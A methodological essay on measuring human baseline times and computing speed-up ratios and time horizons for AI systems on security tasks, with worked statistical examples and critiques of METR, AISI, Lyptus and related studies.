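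The evaluator can also assume that completion times, including those beyond the limit, follow a log-normal distribution. The fit finds the centre and spread that make all ten results most probable, using the exact time for each success and the probability of taking more than eight hours for each failure. For these ten experts, the estimated typical time is about 5.4 hours, more than twice the figure from successes alone.

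| Figure | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes | 2.6 hours | How long did a typical successful expert take? |
| Arithmetic mean of successes | 3.0 hours | How many hours did a successful attempt use on average? |
| Median of all ten | Between 4 and 6 hours | When had half the experts finished? |
| Mean time within the limit | 5.0 hours | How many hours does an attempt use on average, if everyone stops at eight? |
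| Log-normal estimate from all ten | 5.4 hours | How long would a typical expert take with no limit? |
| Total hours ÷ successes | 8.3 hours | How much expert labour does each success cost? |

The log-normal estimate depends the most on assumptions. It is based on the assumption that all ten experts could eventually finish, but the data don't show whether the four who didn't finish would have needed 9 hours, 90 hours, or would never have succeeded. The mean within the limit doesn't require this assumption, but it changes with the limit. If the evaluator had stopped everyone at four hours, the mean would have been 3.2 hours.

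People who quit early make completion rates harder to estimate. Suppose two of the four people who failed gave up after 2.5 hours. From then on, the usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, calculates the share finishing at each step from only the people still working. Five people remain after the two leave. One finishes at three hours, so the estimated share who have not finished falls by a fifth, from 70% to 56%. It then falls to 42% at four hours and 28% at six. The method therefore estimates that 72% of people would finish within eight hours, although only 60% did.

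That is reasonable if the two left for a reason unrelated to the task, such as a sick child. If they left because they were stuck, they were probably slower than the people who stayed, and the curve makes the task look easier than it is. This is why the protocol includes recording why each person left.

A generous time limit avoids much of the problem of unfinished attempts. With σ at 0.67, about 85% of people finish within twice the typical time, and about 95% finish within three times. On very hard tasks, no practical limit will help. In RAND's uplift study, nearly all participants failed the harder attack chains, with or without AI, so the finishers' average time would represent almost none of them. For such a task, researchers can conclude only that it takes most of these people longer than the time they had.

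### METR's reasons for leaving failures out

METR based its times only on successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues explain that estimating how success depends on time for each task would have required many more attempts. They also wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to AI models. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

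METR is right that three or four attempts can't produce a useful survival curve for one task. But an evaluator can assume that completion times vary by a similar factor on every task and estimate that factor from all the tasks together. Each failure then helps estimate how long its task takes. This assumption may be wrong for some tasks, but dropping the failures also relies on an assumption, and probably a worse one.

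The other reason holds for people who lacked the expertise, since they were never part of the group the baseline is supposed to describe. Ideally the evaluator screens them out beforehand, because removing them only after they fail leaves in any equally unqualified person who got lucky. The reason is weaker for people who were interrupted. Someone called away after three hours has still shown that the task takes them more than three hours, and survival methods handle this kind of early exit well.

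*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticises the baselines on similar grounds, because contractors could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, mostly had to stop at eight hours, and had their times included in the average only if they succeeded. METR accepts much of this. Kwa and colleagues say that counting only successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longer ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. In January 2026, METR added that survival analysis would lengthen the measured times.

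Other errors have the opposite effect and make the measured times too long. Reading time inflates the times for the shortest tasks, and METR thinks its times are probably too long overall for experts who do similar work every day, because its contractors had less background knowledge. The net error is therefore unclear, and it probably differs between short and long tasks.

An evaluator who has already collected data like METR's could have somebody who doesn't know how the AI performed watch the recordings and sort the failures by cause. The evaluator could then publish one estimate that leaves out the failures and another that treats them as censored. In the ten-expert example, these estimates are 2.6 and 5.4 hours, so an AI system that took one hour would be between 2.6 and 5.4 times as fast.

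### Expert estimates where nobody was timed

For long or expensive tasks, evaluators often ask experts how long the work would take. In METR's original study, researchers estimated the times for 21 of 169 tasks, using similar tasks and the length of informal test runs. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a later suite of about 230 tasks that also mixes measured and estimated times.

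There is little evidence on how accurate such estimates are, and some are too high while others are too low. METR checked some estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software problems. Annotators had labeled four of the problems "less than 15 minutes", which METR converted to 3.9 minutes. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 32.9. For two problems in the one-to-four-hour category, the estimate was much closer, at 120 minutes compared with a measured 132.

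Part of the eightfold error on the short problems arose because the annotators had imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the software, which the contractors hadn't done.

*APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of AI on work from banking, consulting and law, instead overestimated how long its tasks take people. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks carried out 96 of them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, compared with an estimated 1.70, so the estimates were 24% too long. The paper reports an overestimate of 33%, apparently because it compared the measured times with the average estimate for the whole benchmark, 1.82 hours. Errors on individual tasks may be much larger than either figure, since overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average.

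In cybersecurity, estimators often rely on first-blood times, which are the times of the fastest team to solve each challenge. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used them as the main guide when estimating times for other CTF challenges. Peters later agreed that relying on the fastest teams could help explain why the resulting time horizons were so much shorter than METR's. Peters also relied heavily on AI assistance to make the estimates. In *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters announced plans to pay a security expert for new estimates and reconcile them with first-blood times where available.

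In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested language models as estimators of how long tasks take humans. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 ranked the Cybench challenges in roughly the right order, but their estimates were consistently longer than the first-blood times. The estimates aren't necessarily wrong, because the researchers had asked for an expert's time, which would normally be longer than that of the first team to solve the challenge.

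Liu and colleagues calibrated their method on METR's timed tasks. It infers how long a task takes people from which AI models solve it. On Cybench, 92.3% of its predictions fell between half and double the first-blood time, although the comparison left out challenges that no model had solved. The method can help fill gaps in a difficulty scale, but it is a poor source for a speed-up ratio because it derives the human time from AI performance. It will overestimate the human time for a task that is quick for people but hard for AI.

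An evaluator can calibrate an expert's time estimates by including some tasks that other people will also be timed on. Suppose an expert estimates 1, 2, 4, 4 and 8 hours for five tasks, and the measured times are 1.5, 2, 9, 5 and 20 hours. Dividing each measured time by its estimate gives 1.5, 1, 2.25, 1.25 and 2.5, with a geometric mean of 1.6. The evaluator would then multiply the expert's estimates for untimed tasks by 1.6, so an estimate of 10 hours would become 16.

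That correction is very uncertain. The five ratios vary enough that a 95% range for the untimed task runs from about 5 to 52 hours. The worst underestimate was on the longest task, so the correction for even longer tasks may need to be larger. The evaluator should choose the calibration tasks at random from across the whole range of lengths, because a correction based on short tasks may not apply to long ones.

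The evaluator also needs to tell the expert whose time to estimate, what that person already knows about the target, which tools are available, and whether to give the typical time or the average. It helps to ask several experts separately, get a range from each, and let them revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used this approach, known as the Delphi method, to estimate how much AI helps attackers. One expert apparently ignored the baseline figure provided and gave a number three times lower. Another gave identical answers for easy and hard tasks. The same mistakes could occur in time estimates, and an evaluator can catch them by checking whether each expert's answers rise with difficulty.

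Human times tend to be estimated rather than measured for the longest tasks, where accuracy matters most. METR says that most of its longer tasks lack human timings, and AISI has only a few human timings for the six tasks of eight hours or more in its cyber suite. An evaluator can mark every estimated time, report the result for the timed tasks alone, and recalculate the full result twice, once with all the estimates halved and once with them doubled. If the conclusion changes, the evaluator should use the next few expert timings on the longest tasks.

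## Adjusting both sides and computing the ratio

Suppose an AI system attempts the same task as the ten experts in the earlier example, with each run taking 20 minutes and a quarter of runs succeeding. The experts who succeeded typically took 2.6 hours, and the average attempt, counting those stopped at the eight-hour limit, took 5.0 hours. Dividing these times by 20 minutes gives speed-up ratios of about 8 and 15, but this ignores the AI's failed runs and the human work of setting it up and checking its answers. The AI needs four runs on average to succeed, which take 80 minutes. If the human work adds half an hour, the ratios drop to about 1.4 and 2.7.

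Industrial engineers correct a stopwatch reading for the worker's pace and then add allowances. An evaluator who compares people with AI can keep parts of this procedure, but has to replace the pace rating and make separate corrections on the AI side.

### Replacing the pace rating

Pace ratings work poorly for security work because observers can't see how fast someone is thinking and have no agreed normal pace to compare it with. If an evaluator guessed that an expert was working at 120% of normal pace, the adjusted human time and the speed-up ratio would both rise by 20%.

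The evaluator could instead adapt synthetic rating, in which an engineer compares a worker's times with published ones, by giving each expert a reference task that many people have already done. If people typically take 60 minutes and this expert takes 40, the rating is 150%, and the expert's 2 hours on the main task would count as 3.

One reference task isn't enough, because each person's speed varies from task to task. Suppose the logarithms of completion times have a standard deviation of 0.45 from differences in general speed between people, and 0.5 from one person's variation between tasks. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(0.45² + 0.5²), or about 0.67. A rating based on one reference task removes the 0.45 but adds that task's own variation of 0.5, so the corrected times have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, slightly worse than no correction. With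 four reference tasks, it falls to 0.56.

Even then, the correction assumes that someone who is fast at the reference tasks is equally fast at the main one. That is doubtful if the reference tasks involve web applications and the main one involves cryptography. It seems safer to use reference tasks and skill tests to check that the panel resembles the intended population, then time several people on each task without correcting their times.

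Choosing whose times to use as the human baseline still takes some judgement. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that top engineers would be faster than its contractors, and that different conventions for human times could change its results by a factor of more than 1.25. It considered consistency most important. That works for tracking progress between models, because the same error affects every model, but an error in the human time changes a speed-up ratio by the same factor.

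### Rest, interruptions and preparation

An attempt at a security task may last all day, so the evaluator can record the actual breaks and delays instead of adding a percentage for them.

On long tasks, nights add more to elapsed time than breaks do. Ignoring lunch, a person who works eight hours a day and starts a 20-hour task at nine on Monday will finish at one on Wednesday, 52 hours later. An AI system that also needs 20 hours but never stops would finish 2.6 times as fast, despite working at the same speed. This is a real advantage over one person, but a group of attackers working in shifts could remove it.

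Delay allowances apply to AI agents too, because agents wait for slow tools, crashed machines and rate limits (caps on how much a customer can use a model in a given period). *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) reports runs of roughly 10 hours and divides the clock time into computing, idle waits for usage limits and human review. This format also suits security evaluations, because a user with a higher limit can subtract some of the waiting.

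NPTEL's delay allowance includes the time that machines stand idle because their operator is busy with another one. AI agents can also stand idle when one person supervises several of them, because if two need help at once, one has to wait. Timing a single agent that always gets prompt help would therefore understate the elapsed time for each agent when one person supervises ten.

Preparation time raises a similar issue on both sides. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing AI research experiments, the human experts were paid for 4 to 16 hours of background study before their timed attempts. Those hours should count toward the human time unless the claim is about specialists who already know the field.

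The AI equivalent is the work of building the agent. According to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their agent, while an individual entrant spent 17. Both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, as did Claude Code with little more than a suitable prompt. CAI's development time adds 25 hours per challenge when spread over those 20 challenges, but only 30 minutes per job when spread over 1,000 similar jobs. The evaluator should therefore report development time separately and say how many jobs it would cover.

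### What to count on the AI side

The table shows which costs belong in each kind of time. An agent that runs unattended all night adds nothing to labour time.

| Item | Elapsed time | Labour time |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up for this task | Count it | Count it |
| Failed runs | Count them if the runs follow one another | Count only the human work they cause |
| Waiting for tools or rate limits | Count it | Count it only if a person has to wait too |
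| Supervision | Count it when the AI stops for it | Count all of it |
| Checking and correcting results | Count it up to acceptance | Count it, including time spent on false results |
| Parallel copies | Stop the clock at the first accepted result | Add up the human work on every copy |

An agent's token budget affects both how long a run takes and how likely it is to succeed. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, whose results for two leading models apply to a budget of two million tokens. A larger budget could make an agent more successful but slower, so a ratio shouldn't combine a success rate from one budget with a run time from another.

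Checking can wipe out most of an apparent speed-up. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, calculates the time for a workflow in which the model tries once, an expert reviews the result, and a person does the work if it isn't good enough:

time with AI = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

Here w is how often expert graders preferred the model's work to the human's. Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that OpenAI announced that models can complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, while its paper reports speed-ups of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 once review and rework are included. Lijo calculates that even if GPT-5's work were instant and never needed redoing, review time alone would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times.

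### Expected time per success

If a run takes t and succeeds with probability p, an evaluator who repeats it until it works can expect to need 1/p runs, so

expected time per success = t/p

In the worked example, the average time to a success is 20/0.25, or 80 minutes, but the actual time varies a lot. There is a 32% chance that the first four runs all fail, and it takes eight runs, or 160 minutes, to have about a 90% chance of at least one success.

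The t in the formula is the average length of all runs, including failures. If a quarter of runs succeeded after 20 minutes and the rest failed at a 60-minute limit, the average run would take 50 minutes and each success would take an average of 200 minutes. An evaluator who used only the length of successful runs would get 80 minutes.

The formula also assumes that every run has the same chance of success, which is usually false because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks have a 90% success rate and half have 10%. The average is 50%, so the formula gives two runs per success. But retrying each task until it works takes an average of 1.1 runs for the easy tasks and 10 for the hard ones, or about 5.6 runs per task overall.

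*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) measured this effect in money. Allowing a coding agent up to four attempts instead of one at each of 500 software problems raised its completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and its cost per completed problem from $0.70 to $1.32. The few problems that it solved only on the fourth attempt cost about $10 each. Time would follow the same pattern if the runs were of similar length. An evaluator should therefore calculate t/p for each task separately. For a task that the AI has never solved, t/p is undefined. If the AI has failed in all of ten runs, for example, the evaluator can say only that a success probably takes more than about four runs' worth of time, because ten failures would be unlikely if the true success rate were above 26%.

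Runs must also be independent, which means that one failure doesn't change the next run's chance of success. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, examined an agent that solved 76.1% of problems on its first attempt. If its attempts had been independent, it would be expected to solve 98.6% within three, but it solved 81.2%. Yang attributes the gap to failed attempts that stayed in the model's context, the text it works from, and misled it. Some problems may also have been too hard for the agent, and the two percentages aren't enough to separate these explanations. Another agent started afresh each time and solved 49.5% within five attempts, compared with a prediction of 86.7%. Clearing the context between runs is sensible, but it doesn't help with problems the agent can't solve.

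Finally, a person or program has to recognise that a run has failed before starting the next one. A flag provides an almost perfect check, but a report of a suspected vulnerability doesn't. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also 10% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 32.5% of runs, made up of the 25% that are correct and another 7.5% that are wrong. The expected time per accepted result falls from 80 minutes to 62, which makes the AI look faster when only the checking has got worse. By a formula from *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), the share of accepted results that are wrong is 0.075/0.325, or 23%.

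### The worked ratio

Set-up comes before the AI runs and checking comes after them, so the 30 minutes of human work is added to the 80 minutes of runs. An accepted result therefore takes 110 minutes. Dividing 2.6 hours by 110 minutes gives a ratio of 1.4, and dividing 5.0 hours by the same total gives 2.7.

Neither of these human times fully matches the AI time. The 2.6 hours exclude the experts' failures, while the AI time includes the AI's. The 5.0 hours are the average per attempt, and only six of the ten attempts succeeded. Dividing 5.0 hours by that 60% success rate gives 8.3 expert hours per success, which counts failures in the same way as the AI time and gives a ratio of 4.5. This assumes that a new expert starts the task whenever one fails, just as a new AI run does.

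| AI time | Experts: 2.6 hours | Experts: 5.0 hours | Experts: 8.3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run (20 minutes) | 7.8 | 15 | 25 |
| With failed runs (80 minutes) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| With 30 minutes of human work in total (110 minutes) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| With 30 minutes of human work on every run (200 minutes) | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Including failed runs has the largest effect, dividing every ratio by four. The choice of human time can change the result about threefold. Human work has a modest effect if it takes half an hour in total, but if a person has to inspect every run to find out whether it failed, the effect is large enough to make the AI slower than a typical successful expert.

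The 25% success rate is uncertain. If it comes from 5 successes in 20 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 49%, and the ratio of 4.5 could be anywhere from 1.9 to 7.1. A hundred runs with the same success rate would narrow the range for the ratio to between 3.4 and 5.7. Extra runs are usually much cheaper than extra experts, so there is little reason to stop at 20.

The human time is also uncertain because it comes from only ten experts. To account for both sources of uncertainty, the evaluator can resample the experts and runs with replacement several thousand times, recalculate the ratio each time and report the middle 95% of the results. The choice between 2.6, 5.0 and 8.3 hours for the human time doesn't belong in this interval, because it affects what the ratio means and more data wouldn't settle it. A clear report would therefore give the ratio as 4.5 per success with its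 interval, then say that it falls to 1.4 if the human time covers only successful experts.

It would also give the saving in labour. The experts worked 8.3 hours per success, while the AI needed half an hour of human work, so labour fell by a factor of about 17.

A team could also follow GDPval's method and try the AI once, then give the task to an expert if it failed, instead of repeating the run until it succeeds. The expected time would be 20 + 30 + 0.75 × 300, or 275 minutes, compared with 300 for an expert alone, a speed-up of only 1.1. The success rate would rise from 60% to 70% if the AI and the experts fail independently.

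### Parallel copies

Running several copies at once reduces elapsed time but uses more computing. With four copies, the chance that at least one succeeds in the first 20 minutes is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If all four fail, the team starts another four. On average this takes 29 minutes and 5.9 runs, compared with 80 minutes and 4 runs for a single copy. Adding the 30 minutes of human work gives 59 minutes, so the ratio against 8.3 hours rises from 4.5 to 8.4.

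But four experts could also attempt the task at once. If we pick four of the ten at random, the fastest takes 1.9 hours on average, and the ratio of the four experts' time to the four copies' time is only 1.9. Most of the apparent speed-up of 8.4 came from letting only the AI copies work in parallel.

Comparing one expert with many copies can still be fair, because an attacker may be able to afford a hundred copies of an agent but not a hundred experts. The claim then has to state the number of copies and their cost. More copies can't remove the half hour of human set-up and checking, which would limit the ratio to 17 even if the first run always succeeded instantly.

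### The same output on both sides

A speed-up ratio means little unless both sides produce work of the same standard and succeed about equally often. One way to match success rates is to compare how long each side takes to reach the same rate. Six of the ten experts (60%) had finished after 6 hours. The AI passes 60% with its fourth run, after 110 minutes including the human part, so by this measure it is 3.3 times as fast. This comparison requires no assumption about what happens to the experts who failed.

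Quality is harder to match when nobody can check the result automatically. Lijo recommends a blind audit of both sides' work, with the extra errors reported next to the time saved. If the errors can't be removed, dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives the break-even time for fixing one error. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, so it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

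People who trust an AI system too much may appear faster for this reason. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked business briefs, each containing nine figures. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but the same test is easy to run on them.

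Human work needs checking too. If a company has a second tester confirm every finding, that time belongs in both the human and the AI totals. Adding it only to the AI total would make the speed-up look too small.

### Averaging over tasks

When a comparison covers several tasks, the choice of average can determine which side looks faster. Suppose one task takes a person 1 hour and the AI 10 minutes, and another takes a person 10 hours and the AI 20 hours. The ratios of human time to AI time are 6 and 0.5, with an arithmetic mean of 3.25 and a geometric mean of 1.7. But the person needs 11 hours for both tasks and the AI needs just over 20, so the ratio of the totals is 0.55.

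The ratio of totals suits somebody who has to do all the tasks, while the geometric mean describes a typical task. Lijo found that this choice also matters in real data. METR's trial of AI tools with experienced software developers shows a slowdown of 19% or 24% on the same 246 tasks, depending on which summary is used.

A single average can also hide large differences between types of task. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) breaks down the CAI agents' overall speed-up of 11 by type of challenge. The ratio was 741 for robotics and 0.47 for cryptography, where the agents took about twice as long as people. A different mix of challenges would have produced a very different overall ratio.

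### Attack graphs drafted 60 to 245 times faster

An attack graph is a diagram showing how each step in an attack leads to the next. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had five language models draw such graphs from the logs of five security tests. They report that the models were 60 to 245 times faster than human experts and more than 140 times cheaper.

The human times were 30, 30, 45, 45 and 90 minutes. These round numbers look more like estimates than measurements, but rounding matters little when the ratio is 60. The larger problem is that the people and the models did different jobs. Two human experts replayed each log and went through its messages one by one to build a reference graph, which the researchers then used to judge the models' drafts. The drafts matched 70–90% of the nodes (steps and findings) in the experts' graphs. In one case, a model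 finished 191 times faster than the human but missed the vulnerability that the graph was supposed to show.

The ratio also leaves out the time an expert would spend checking and correcting each draft. The table shows the effect of adding 10 minutes per draft for this. That figure is only an illustration, and someone who had to replay the log might need much longer.

| Human time | Reported ratio across the five models | Ratio with 10 minutes of checking |
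|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (two logs) | 60–191 | 2.9–3.0 |
| 45 minutes (two logs) | 75–245 | 4.2–4.4 |
| 90 minutes (one log) | 86–168 | 8.2–8.5 |

When checking time is included, the model's speed hardly affects the result. A model that took 11 seconds and one that took 36 would save an expert almost the same time.

The high ratios are more defensible for the way the researchers used the graphs. Their software turned each graph into advice for an AI agent during an attack exercise. Nobody checked it, and a human version would have taken 30 minutes, which was too long to be useful. The agent succeeded in 6 of 14 runs with advice written by a language model, compared with 2 of 15 without advice. That is encouraging, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

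For this exercise, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did account for failures, using t/p. With the advice, the expected time per success fell from 126 minutes to 47. The 126-minute figure is based on only two successes in 15 runs, so the true value could be anything from about 40 minutes to 17 hours. The paper describes the run times in the formula as those of successful runs. If so, and if the failed runs continued to the 40-minute limit, the expected times would be about 277 and 74 minutes, and the advice would have helped more than the paper reports.

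### Claude in security competitions

Anthropic entered Claude in seven security competitions in 2025 and concluded that when Claude can solve a challenge, it is at least as fast as elite human teams. The clearest evidence came from the Hack The Box contest between AI and human teams in March, where Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges.

The researcher running Claude was moving into a new apartment and started it 32 minutes late. Claude finished 30th of 161 teams. Anthropic calculated that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time, and that it kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. Removing the delay is reasonable when measuring how fast Claude works, but an organisation that wants to know how soon it would get results should include such delays, since people will sometimes start their agents late.

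Several copies of Claude worked on different challenges at the same time, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. If five copies split 20 challenges evenly and took 10 minutes on each, they would finish in 40 minutes. A team of five people who each needed 40 minutes per challenge would take 160 minutes, so the copies would be 4 times as fast. The five copies would be 20 times as fast as one person, but a single copy would take 200 minutes, which is longer than the team would take. Anthropic argues that adding agents is easier than finding more human experts, which is a good reason to allow parallel copies when comparing elapsed time. But without the number of copies and the size of the human teams, readers can't work out how fast one copy is compared with one person.

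The condition "when Claude can solve a challenge" also excludes failures. Claude solved nothing in two of the hardest competitions, PlaidCTF and the qualifier for DEF CON's contest, so there is no solve time from which to compute a speed-up ratio for either. About 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved nothing, which makes Claude's result there less surprising.

The March contest suited AI agents better than most contests do. Its organisers chose challenges that contestants could solve on their own computers, and aimed to make them hard enough that the organisers' own agent would solve about half. In the larger Cyber Apocalypse contest a week later, about two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with other machines, and the best AI agent solved 20 of 62.

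The period a team chooses to report also affects its rank. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), an earlier paper by CAI's developers, reports that their agent ranked sixth in the first three hours of the March contest, after which they paused it. It was 20th in the final table. Both ranks are accurate, but the human teams had another 45 hours to catch up after the agent stopped.

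## Using human task time to scale AI ability

Evaluators can also use human times to put AI ability on a scale. They measure how often an AI system completes tasks that take humans different amounts of time, then report its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. METR introduced the method for software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. Peters, AISI and the nonprofit Lyptus Research have since applied it to cyberattacks.

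### Fitting the curve

The evaluator first assigns each task the time a human needs to complete it, using timed attempts where possible and expert estimates otherwise. The AI system then attempts each task several times. METR now uses six runs per task, or about 1,000 in all. Finally, the evaluator fits a curve relating the AI's probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from 5 to 10 minutes is the same size as one from 5 to 10 hours.

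The usual curve is the logistic one, which METR uses in a form equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p = 1/2. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

In this invented example, an AI system attempts five tasks ten times each.

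| Human time | Successes in 10 runs | Probability from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 minutes | 9 | 92% |
| 15 minutes | 8 | 77% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 8% |

The best fit has h = 60 minutes and β = 0.86, so the 50% horizon is one hour. Setting p to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β) = 60 × 0.25^(1/0.86) ≈ 12 minutes

The 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports roughly the same gap. Two studies that use different success rates can therefore give very different horizons for the same model.

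Because the curve has only two parameters, results on easy tasks also affect the horizon for hard ones. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow. Without them, the curve stayed high for longer and then dropped more steeply, so the 80% horizon nearly doubled but the curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

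### What a three-hour horizon means

A time horizon is measured in human task time and doesn't include the AI's own time, so a three-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for three hours or that it speeds up work threefold. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, but it doesn't publish exact times because they vary with the company running the model and with the agent's set-up. METR explains that to get from a horizon to a speed-up, researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the remaining work themselves.

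A model with a 50% horizon of a given length can have very different success rates on individual tasks of about that length. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Each of METR's tasks is a single piece of work that can't easily be divided. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, checking 1,000 servers for one known flaw is a short task done 1,000 times, however many hours the whole job would take one person.

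A time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software work, partly because models were poor at perceiving the screen. It also warns against delegating every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, since some work needs a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

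### The cyber results and their baselines

In July 2025, Peters combined 552 tasks from five collections, ranging from typing a single command to CTF challenges that took the first successful team many hours. The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes. Only the 40 Cybench challenges came with recorded human times. Peters did some of the shortest tasks by hand to time them, and the remaining times were estimates.

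Peters ran each model only once per task, and the small o4-mini scored slightly higher than larger models, probably by chance. To fix several of these weaknesses, Peters planned a follow-up study with three to five runs per task and more tasks involving flaws in real software. The resulting Lyptus study used ten security professionals, according to Peters on the grant page *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*.

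Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI 452*, reports that the Lyptus study had 291 tasks with time estimates calibrated by ten professionals. The study found 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI focuses on the 80% horizon. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of 8 months three months earlier. Leaving any single model out of the newer estimate keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than the trend.

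| | Peters | Lyptus Research | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times | Mostly estimates, guided by first-blood times | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | Measured for over a third of tasks, estimated for the rest |
| Horizon | 6 minutes at 50% | About 3 hours at 50% | 16 minutes at 80%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Doubling time | 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
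| Limit on the AI | 15 or 25 tool calls per CTF challenge | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |

AISI's figure of 16 minutes, which looks much closer to Peters's result than to Lyptus's, is an 80% horizon. If success falls with task length as it does in METR's data, the same model's 50% horizon would be about 80 minutes.

### Newer models and a new baseline

Better models explain only part of the 32-fold rise from 6 minutes to 3.2 hours. Opus 4.6 came out ten months after o4-mini, the best model in Peters's study. At Peters's rate of one doubling every five months, the horizon would have grown fourfold in that time, to 24 minutes, which leaves a factor of eight unexplained.

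Some of the eightfold gap may be real progress, because Clark reports that the newest models were above both of Lyptus's trend lines. The human times probably explain some of it too. In the earlier first-blood example, the fastest of 100 teams took 1.8 hours on a challenge that took the typical team 10 hours. If Peters's times were too short by a similar factor, correcting them would lengthen every horizon more than fivefold. Nobody knows how many teams each of his times was drawn from, so the example shows only that the baseline could account for most of the gap.

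An AI's measured time horizon also depends on the limits set for it during testing. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus raised its budget from 2 million tokens to 10 million, with the same model and human times. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, an increase of that size would otherwise take about ten months. Peters's limit of 25 tool calls may have held his models back in the same way.

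Keeping the model fixed would separate these effects better. Both studies tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so comparing o3's horizon in the two would show the combined effect of every difference between them except newer models. Recalculating that horizon on the tasks the studies share, using the same model runs with each study's human times in turn, would then show the effect of the human baseline alone. Lyptus has published its data, so others could do this.

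Baselines can also change within one organisation. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the attack in The Last Ones, and later raised the estimate to 20. A model that completes the attack seems to have done 43% more human work under the later estimate.

### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

If an evaluator underestimates every human time by a factor of five, every horizon will also be five times too short, but the doubling time won't change. A horizon that grew from 6 minutes to 12 in five months would, after correction, have grown from 30 minutes to 60 over the same period. An evaluator can therefore be badly wrong about how long tasks take a typical expert and still measure the rate of progress well.

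Errors that grow with task length affect the trend, but often only slightly. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in human time, which is 13.3 doublings. If the errors increased steadily until the longest tasks' times were overestimated twofold relative to the shortest, progress across the whole range would look like 14.3 doublings, and the measured doubling time would be 7% too short. METR also found that adding random errors to the human times had little effect on its results.

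The level of the horizons is much less certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of the true time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. With errors this large, some tasks appear among the longest only because somebody overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The published error bars don't account for this problem, and they are already wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

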